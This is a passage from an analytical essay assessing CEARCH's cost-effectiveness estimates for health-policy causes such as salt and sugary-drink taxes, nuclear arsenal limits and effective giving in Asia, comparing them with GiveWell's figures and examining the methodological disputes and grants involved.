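This complicates the case for the tenfold rule. Tan said that comparing countries takes too long for the earlier rounds, so a cause has to pass the threshold without that gain. CEARCH's shallow score for diets low in fruit and vegetables is 1,970 DALYs per USD 100,000, about 3x. A sevenfold gain would take it well past 10x if nothing else changed. But even with the gain from choosing countries, both high blood pressure and diabetes came out of the deep round far below their shallow scores, as CEARCH's reasoning in 2022 would suggest. Those shallow scores were 300x and 1,000x, where the optimizer's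 curse is strongest, so the two results are weak evidence of how a cause that starts at 3x would fare.

Tan's *Deep Report on Diabetes* gives the August 2025 score with a 9% chance of success. In November 2025, CEARCH's table of results had an even lower score, 35,135. CEARCH has not explained why the scores fell from the 2023 figures or why the two later scores differ.

### Which causes got through

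In November 2025 that table had 24 entries covering 22 causes, since nuclear war and climate change each appeared twice with different interventions. Nineteen entries were shallow, two were intermediate and three were deep. The three deep ones were high blood pressure, diabetes, and ways to feed people after a global catastrophe, which scored 24,237. CEARCH recommended all three.

The deep round had therefore not yet eliminated any causes, while the shallow round had eliminated twelve of the 22. But CEARCH makes most of its selection before any research begins. The longlist numbers in the table go up to 749, so CEARCH has probably studied only about 3% of the list. The tenfold rule plays no part in choosing which causes get that first week. CEARCH clearly did not pick them at random, since six of the 22 are closely related: high blood pressure, diabetes, coronary heart disease, obesity, low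 physical activity, and diets low in fruit and vegetables.

Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee another round, either. Five shallow entries scored at least 10x but had gone no further:

| Cause | DALYs averted per USD 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war (limiting arsenals) | 3,341,695 |
| Coronary heart disease | 18,503 |
| Noise at work | 15,997 |
| Effective giving for doctors | 14,411 |
| Obesity | 14,086 |

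Research on low physical activity had also stopped, one round later. In January 2024 CEARCH estimated that a long-term public education campaign to make people more active would avert 12,065 DALYs per USD 100,000, and nearly two years later the cause was still at the intermediate stage.

CEARCH does not appear to have published its reasons for not advancing these six. Overlap may explain some of them. CEARCH estimates that a tax on sugary drinks does twice as much good by reducing heart disease as by reducing diabetes, so a deep report on coronary heart disease might lead to a policy it already recommends. Overlap wouldn't explain noise at work, which has little in common with the causes that advanced, or limits on nuclear arsenals, which have by far the highest score in the table. CEARCH has a small team and may have run out of time.

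The recommendations have so far led to modest grants. Tan reports that CEARCH and the donors it advises have granted USD 150,000 for work on salt policy and USD 63,000 for work on sugary drink taxes. He says that many grantmakers are uncomfortable with projects that will probably fail but would do a great deal of good if they succeeded.

In January 2026, effective giving in Asia became the fourth cause to receive a deep report. Tan had recommended it in August 2025, after the intermediate round, so CEARCH does not always wait for the last round before it backs a cause. In the deep round, experts were pessimistic, and charities that CEARCH surveyed said they struggled to raise money in Asia from donors outside effective altruism. CEARCH weighed this against the progress of new organisations in Hong Kong and India, the chance to reach East Asian students at British and American universities,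 and its own connections in the region.

The score fell by only 8%, from 8,791 to 8,106. In the same report, CEARCH estimates that USD 20,000 given to GiveWell's charities averts 146 DALYs, which makes effective giving in Asia about 11 times as cost-effective as those charities. A further fall of about 10% would bring the score down to the threshold.

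## How far can the estimates be trusted?

CEARCH estimates that lobbying for salt policy is about 30 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. The best outside check is GiveWell's *Dietary Salt Modification for Reducing Cardiovascular Risk* (2025), a preliminary estimate for a programme in China and India. GiveWell expects the programme to avert a death for about USD 855, which would make it 14 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, above GiveWell's funding bar of 10 times.

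Tan described this result as "about 5x existing GiveWell top charities". He did not show his working, but the figure matches a comparison of costs per life saved, using USD 3,500 to 5,500 for the top charities. Those charities mostly save young children, though. GiveWell values averting a typical death from heart disease or stroke at about a quarter of averting the death of a child under five, because the adult has fewer years left. On that scale, the top charities' cost is equivalent to USD 875 to 1,375 per cardiovascular death averted, and the salt programme is only 1.0 to 1.6 times as cost-effective. That fits GiveWell's own figure of 14 against a bar of 10, a ratio of 1.4. CEARCH's DALYs also count years of life rather than deaths, so its 30x should be compared with a figure nearer 1.4x than 5x.

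### Why the two salt estimates differ

GiveWell and CEARCH scored different interventions. GiveWell modelled a three-year, USD 9.7 million programme for an area of 40 million people, mainly to get them to switch to salt in which potassium replaces some of the sodium. GiveWell attributes about 77% of the benefit to this switch and only 23% to people eating less salt overall, the aim of CEARCH's policies.

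The evidence for potassium salt substitutes is fairly strong. In a five-year trial of about 21,000 people at high risk of stroke in 600 Chinese villages, those who received the substitute had 13% fewer cardiovascular deaths (95% confidence interval 4% to 21%). GiveWell knows of no trial able to detect an effect of eating less salt on deaths, and doubts that anyone will run one, so it has to infer the effect from how salt affects blood pressure and how blood pressure affects deaths. Most experts accept that reasoning, but the cardiologist Franz Messerli, who reviewed GiveWell's work, thinks the evidence is too weak for any conclusion about the general public. The experts CEARCH interviewed agreed with one another, but they were answering different questions.

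Even so, different assumptions about the health effects of sodium don't seem to explain the gap. Tan assumes that cutting sodium intake by 100 mg a day removes 0.1% of the burden of high blood pressure. GiveWell's figures for a Chinese salt campaign imply that the same cut prevents something like 0.2% of cardiovascular deaths, before GiveWell discounts for weak evidence. If anything, CEARCH's assumption is more cautious.

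The bigger difference is in how many years of benefit each organisation counts. GiveWell counts 4.25 for its programme, whereas CEARCH's first model of a salt tax counted the equivalent of 44, which alone makes a tenfold difference. A law can reasonably be expected to outlast a publicity campaign, and Resolve to Save Lives, a non-profit that works on salt reduction, told GiveWell the same. GiveWell also expects its own score to fall once it includes what governments spend, a cost that CEARCH discounts heavily. A reader who doubts the 30x should probably look first at how long salt laws last and how heavily government spending should be discounted.

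A second estimate comes from Charity Entrepreneurship, which considered salt as an idea for a new charity. Fairless (2024), in *Advocacy for salt intake reduction*, modelled a campaign to make food producers use less salt:

| Estimate | DALYs averted per USD 100,000 | GiveWell multiple, using CEARCH's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fairless, Indonesia | 86,600 | about 120x |
| CEARCH, best countries | 23,168 | about 30x |
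| Fairless, Georgia | 1,380 | about 2x |

CEARCH's score falls between the two, but almost any score would fall within a range this wide. The 90% interval for Indonesia alone runs from slightly harmful to more than three times the central figure. The study is also not independent of CEARCH. Fairless thanks Tan for "extensive support and advice" and says the work benefited greatly from CEARCH's earlier research. Fairless and CEARCH both put the chance of success at around 10%, but they drew on overlapping knowledge of the same few campaigns.

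GiveWell has also looked at taxes on sugary drinks, though only internally. According to Tan, its main worry was that the Global Burden of Disease study's estimates of the harm from these drinks changed wildly between editions, for reasons neither organisation could work out. Tan sees no sign that the estimates are too high on average and is happy to go ahead. But CEARCH picked diabetes partly because the estimates were high, so they are more likely to be too high than if it had picked a cause at random.

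### Tan's threefold correction

When the commenter Vasco Grilo asked how good CEARCH's grants were compared with GiveWell's charities, Tan gave a nominal figure of 30x to 50x. But GiveWell is stricter about each input and makes more adjustments. An internal CEARCH analysis suggested that CEARCH's figures might be up to three times too high relative to GiveWell's, so what CEARCH calls 10x may be closer to 3x. Tan's more conservative guess for the grants was therefore 9x to 15x, with high uncertainty.

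A cause that passes the tenfold rule should therefore still beat GiveWell's charities after the correction. The margin is enough for a cause like salt policy, but it is much smaller for effective giving in Asia, whose estimate would fall from 11x to a little over 3x.

The correction only adjusts CEARCH's figures to GiveWell's level of strictness. It would not fix a mistake about how long a law lasts or how often lobbying works. Even after the correction, the salt estimate of 9x is still about six times GiveWell's result for its own programme. In the first round, the same margin also has to allow for the optimism of estimates based on a week's research.

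### Two scores for nuclear war

CEARCH's scores for abolishing nuclear weapons and for limiting arsenals, four months apart, came from the same formula but from very different inputs.

| | Abolition, October 2022 | Arsenal limits, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| DALYs at stake | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 3.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Chance that lobbying succeeds | 0.000016% | 1.5% |
| Share of the harm that success removes | all | 48% |
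| Cost of the campaign | USD 12.5 million | USD 17.6 million |
| DALYs averted per USD 100,000 | 248 | 3,341,695 |

Three of the four inputs became less favourable to arsenal limits, so the whole advantage comes from the chance of success, which is over 90,000 times higher. Some increase makes sense, because Washington and Moscow have signed many treaties to limit nuclear weapons, while countries have given up their nuclear weapons entirely only in unusual circumstances, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

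But CEARCH also changed the track record it relied on. For abolition, it looked at the treaties against chemical and biological weapons and at the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, but gave almost all the weight to the campaign, which has never persuaded a nuclear power to disarm. For arsenal limits, it replaced the campaign with past negotiations between governments over nuclear arms, and the outside-view estimate rose to 17%. CEARCH acknowledged that those negotiations mostly took place because the governments already wanted a deal, so it also made an inside-view estimate. It gave lobbyists a 0.7% chance of persuading the United States, 0.3% for China and 0.1% for Russia, each on the condition that the others agreed. Multiplied together, these give 0.0000021%.

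CEARCH then averaged the two views, giving the pessimistic inside view about ten times the weight of the other. The inside view's estimate still had almost no effect on the answer. One eleventh of the other view's 17% is 1.5%, so the answer would have been the same if the inside view had put the chance of success at zero.

A commenter pointed out that a geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is better suited to numbers this far apart. With the same weights, it gives a chance of about 0.00001%. Grilo calculated that, at this chance, lobbying for arsenal limits would be about 3% as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, rather than 5,000 times as cost-effective.

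The ordinary average is correct if there is a one-in-eleven chance that past negotiations are the right guide. If the two views are noisy estimates of the same number, the geometric mean is better. Tan said he had come to prefer the geometric mean when estimates differ because of their methods, as they do here. However, the inside view was probably too low, since the three governments' decisions would be linked, as the same commenter noted. The cause could be anything from a bad buy to an extraordinary one. CEARCH had called the result robust because the chance of success could fall a thousandfold and still leave the cause ahead of GiveWell, but switching to the geometric mean cuts that chance by a factor of more than a hundred thousand.

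CEARCH also seems to have made an arithmetic error. It says that USD 17.6 million would solve 0.007 of the problem, which is 0.00004 per USD 100,000, but it used 0.00009. Its stated inputs give about 1.5 million DALYs, less than half the published score.

Asked why arsenal limits never got a second round, Tan could not remember the precise reason, but thought it was doubt about tractability and a suspicion that the estimate would fall, perhaps by a couple of orders of magnitude, because it was so sensitive to "even small methodological changes". He now considers the report out of date. The estimate for salt policy is much less sensitive to the choice of method. Tan's first outside and inside views of a sodium tax were 12% and 17%, so any average gives about the same answer.

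### What is the freedom to eat salt worth?

Taxes on salt and sugar impose a loss on people who like salty food and sweet drinks. In May 2023, CEARCH invited effective altruists and the wider public to answer a survey about how much this loss matters compared with health. Tan concludes that it reduces the value of salt policy by 8% and the value of the tax on sugary drinks by 0.4%.

CEARCH based its figure for drinks on answers from sixteen people, whom it asked about the loss in two ways. It first asked for a chain of comparisons: how bad life imprisonment is compared with death, how bad a life without tasty food is compared with imprisonment, and so on down to a life without sugary drinks. It also asked what share of a year's income they would pay to be exempt from a ban for a year. According to a commenter called Daniel, who went through the spreadsheet, the chain gave a loss of 0.016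 DALYs per person per year and the payment question gave 0.0012. CEARCH gave the second ten times the weight because its answers varied less. Daniel replied that they varied less only because they were all smaller, and that a tenfold disagreement suggests the two questions measure different things.

His other objection was more serious. At 0.001 DALYs per person, the enjoyment lost to a worldwide ban would amount to about 8 million DALYs a year. By CEARCH's own figures, the ban would prevent about one case of diabetes in 26, worth some 3.5 million DALYs, so on those numbers it would do more harm than good.

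Tan agreed that CEARCH had probably made a mistake in converting the loss into a percentage, but said Daniel's calculation left out economic gains, the choice of the best countries, and heart disease. If a tax does twice as much good through heart disease as through diabetes, as CEARCH estimates, including heart disease brings the health gain to about 10.5 million DALYs, and the ban comes out slightly ahead. This result is still far from a loss of 0.4%.

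Two of Tan's choices account for much of the remaining distance:

- **The average.** Tan switched to a geometric mean of the answers above zero, which cut the loss from 0.001 DALYs to 0.0002. A commenter had argued for the ordinary mean, because people really do differ in how much they like these drinks, and their losses add up. This seems right, and it is also the rule Tan himself gave in the nuclear discussion for policies that affect people differently.
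- **The curve.** A 20% tax means people can afford 17% fewer drinks, which Tan counts as a loss of only 2% of their freedom. The same curve implies that someone who had to give up 90% of their drinks would keep 80% of their freedom. Some discount is fair, since people give up the drinks they value least first, but Tan offered no evidence for one this steep.

Salt policy would look cost-effective even if CEARCH had greatly underestimated this loss. A loss five times CEARCH's figure would remove 40% of the benefit and leave a score of around 20x. The loss would have to be more than twelve times CEARCH's figure to cancel the whole benefit.

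Kristof Redei, a former software engineer who writes about harm reduction, objects to a different step. The survey's respondents were mostly effective altruists, and CEARCH reduced their answers, reasoning that educated people care more than most about liberty. In *The case for an autonomy prior in global health*, Redei argues that this treats people's strong concern for autonomy as a reason to give it less weight.

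Tan replies that CEARCH wants to know what the average human thinks, and that political scientists have repeatedly found more libertarian values among the highly educated. He is right in principle: correcting for an unrepresentative sample is normal, and it would apply equally if the respondents cared too little. The size and even the direction of the correction are much less certain. People who value liberty in general may not mind a tax on soft drinks. Daniel found two American polls on soda taxes, in which Republicans were either more opposed than Democrats or not significantly different from them, and most American effective altruists are Democrats. Some respondents also put the loss at zero, which may be more common among health-conscious graduates than among the people who would pay the tax.

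In *Paternalism Across the World*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues surveyed about 60,000 people in 58 countries and found striking differences in attitudes to paternalism between and within countries. A single adjustment for education, applied to 16 volunteers, can't capture that variation.

More broadly, Redei proposes a strong presumption against coercive health policies, whatever a particular calculation shows. He argues that researchers tend not to smoke, drink much or eat badly, so they easily undervalue what they would restrict. Tan answers that this puts freedom above life and health without justification, and that people generally prefer life to freedom. For example, they would choose prison over execution. But few people who salt their dinner face a choice like that; they are accepting a small risk for a daily pleasure, and many do so knowingly.

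Redei also complains that analysts pass over less coercive options too quickly, and GiveWell's work on salt gives this complaint some support. Potassium salt can be sold alongside ordinary salt without a tax or mandate, and it has better evidence behind it. Tan says CEARCH considered it and liked it, but was put off by the price, which one expert guessed was double that of ordinary salt. He plans to have CEARCH's partners raise it with governments.

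### If AI changes the next few decades

CEARCH's estimates for health policies count benefits that arrive over decades. Grilo asked whether these forecasts still made sense if advanced AI was coming, and cited the AI researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate of 20 years until AI can do all remote work. By Grilo's calculation, lobbying for soda taxes would keep 3.88% of its cost-effectiveness if everything after ten years were ignored, and 0.637% if the cut-off were five years. CEARCH's estimate of 50x would fall to about 2x or 0.3x. Grilo didn't endorse either cut-off, and expected full automation to take decades. A strict cut-off would also lower the estimated cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's charities, because most of the years of life that a rescued child gains would fall after it.

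Tan replied that CEARCH already discounts for global catastrophes, and that he is sceptical both of AI wiping people out and of very optimistic growth forecasts. Faster growth would weaken the case for raising incomes, he said, but it would affect health less directly. It might even make prevention more valuable, since richer people eat more and get more of the diseases CEARCH works on.

CEARCH's early reports based their catastrophe discount on nuclear war alone. The report on arsenals left AI out because it was unclear how forecasts of powerful AI translate into a risk of extinction, which in practice sets the risk at zero. Adding a moderate AI risk of 1% a year would not change much, since a benefit 30 years away would keep about three quarters of its value. A medical breakthrough, which Tan's reply does not consider, would matter more. If AI helped researchers find cheap, lasting treatments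 for high blood pressure or diabetes in the 2030s, most of the disease that CEARCH expects a tax to prevent would disappear anyway.

CEARCH does not appear to have scored any AI cause itself. Its results table listed no AI causes in November 2025, and the EA Forum's page on CEARCH listed no report on AI policy or AI risk in July 2026.

### What the research has moved

The USD 150,000 in salt grants pays for projects that press governments to make food producers use less salt and help governments do it. If the 30x estimate is right, the grants do as much good as USD 4.5 million given to GiveWell's charities. At Tan's more conservative 9x, the figure is about USD 1.35 million.

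The USD 63,000 that Tan and five other donors gave for soda taxes pays for help with enforcing them, whereas CEARCH's 50x estimate is for lobbying governments to adopt them. Enforcement may be just as good a use of money, but the estimate doesn't show that.

Tan puts the total for this kind of health policy at about USD 100,000 a year, and says CEARCH helped a partner move ten times as much for mental health. CEARCH's work on feeding people after a nuclear or volcanic winter had moved no money when Tan described it. CEARCH had recommended grants to several donors, but none had shown concrete interest.

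CEARCH's influence on other funders is harder to measure. Charity Entrepreneurship recommended salt policy as an idea for a new charity in 2024, and credited CEARCH. Tan reports that GiveWell has granted USD 700,000 to Resolve to Save Lives for salt reduction in China. CEARCH had earlier evaluated that organisation for another funder and recommended its salt work in South and South-East Asia, so CEARCH may have helped draw attention to the organisation. But GiveWell had already written a version of its salt report by February 2021, more than a year before Tan founded CEARCH.
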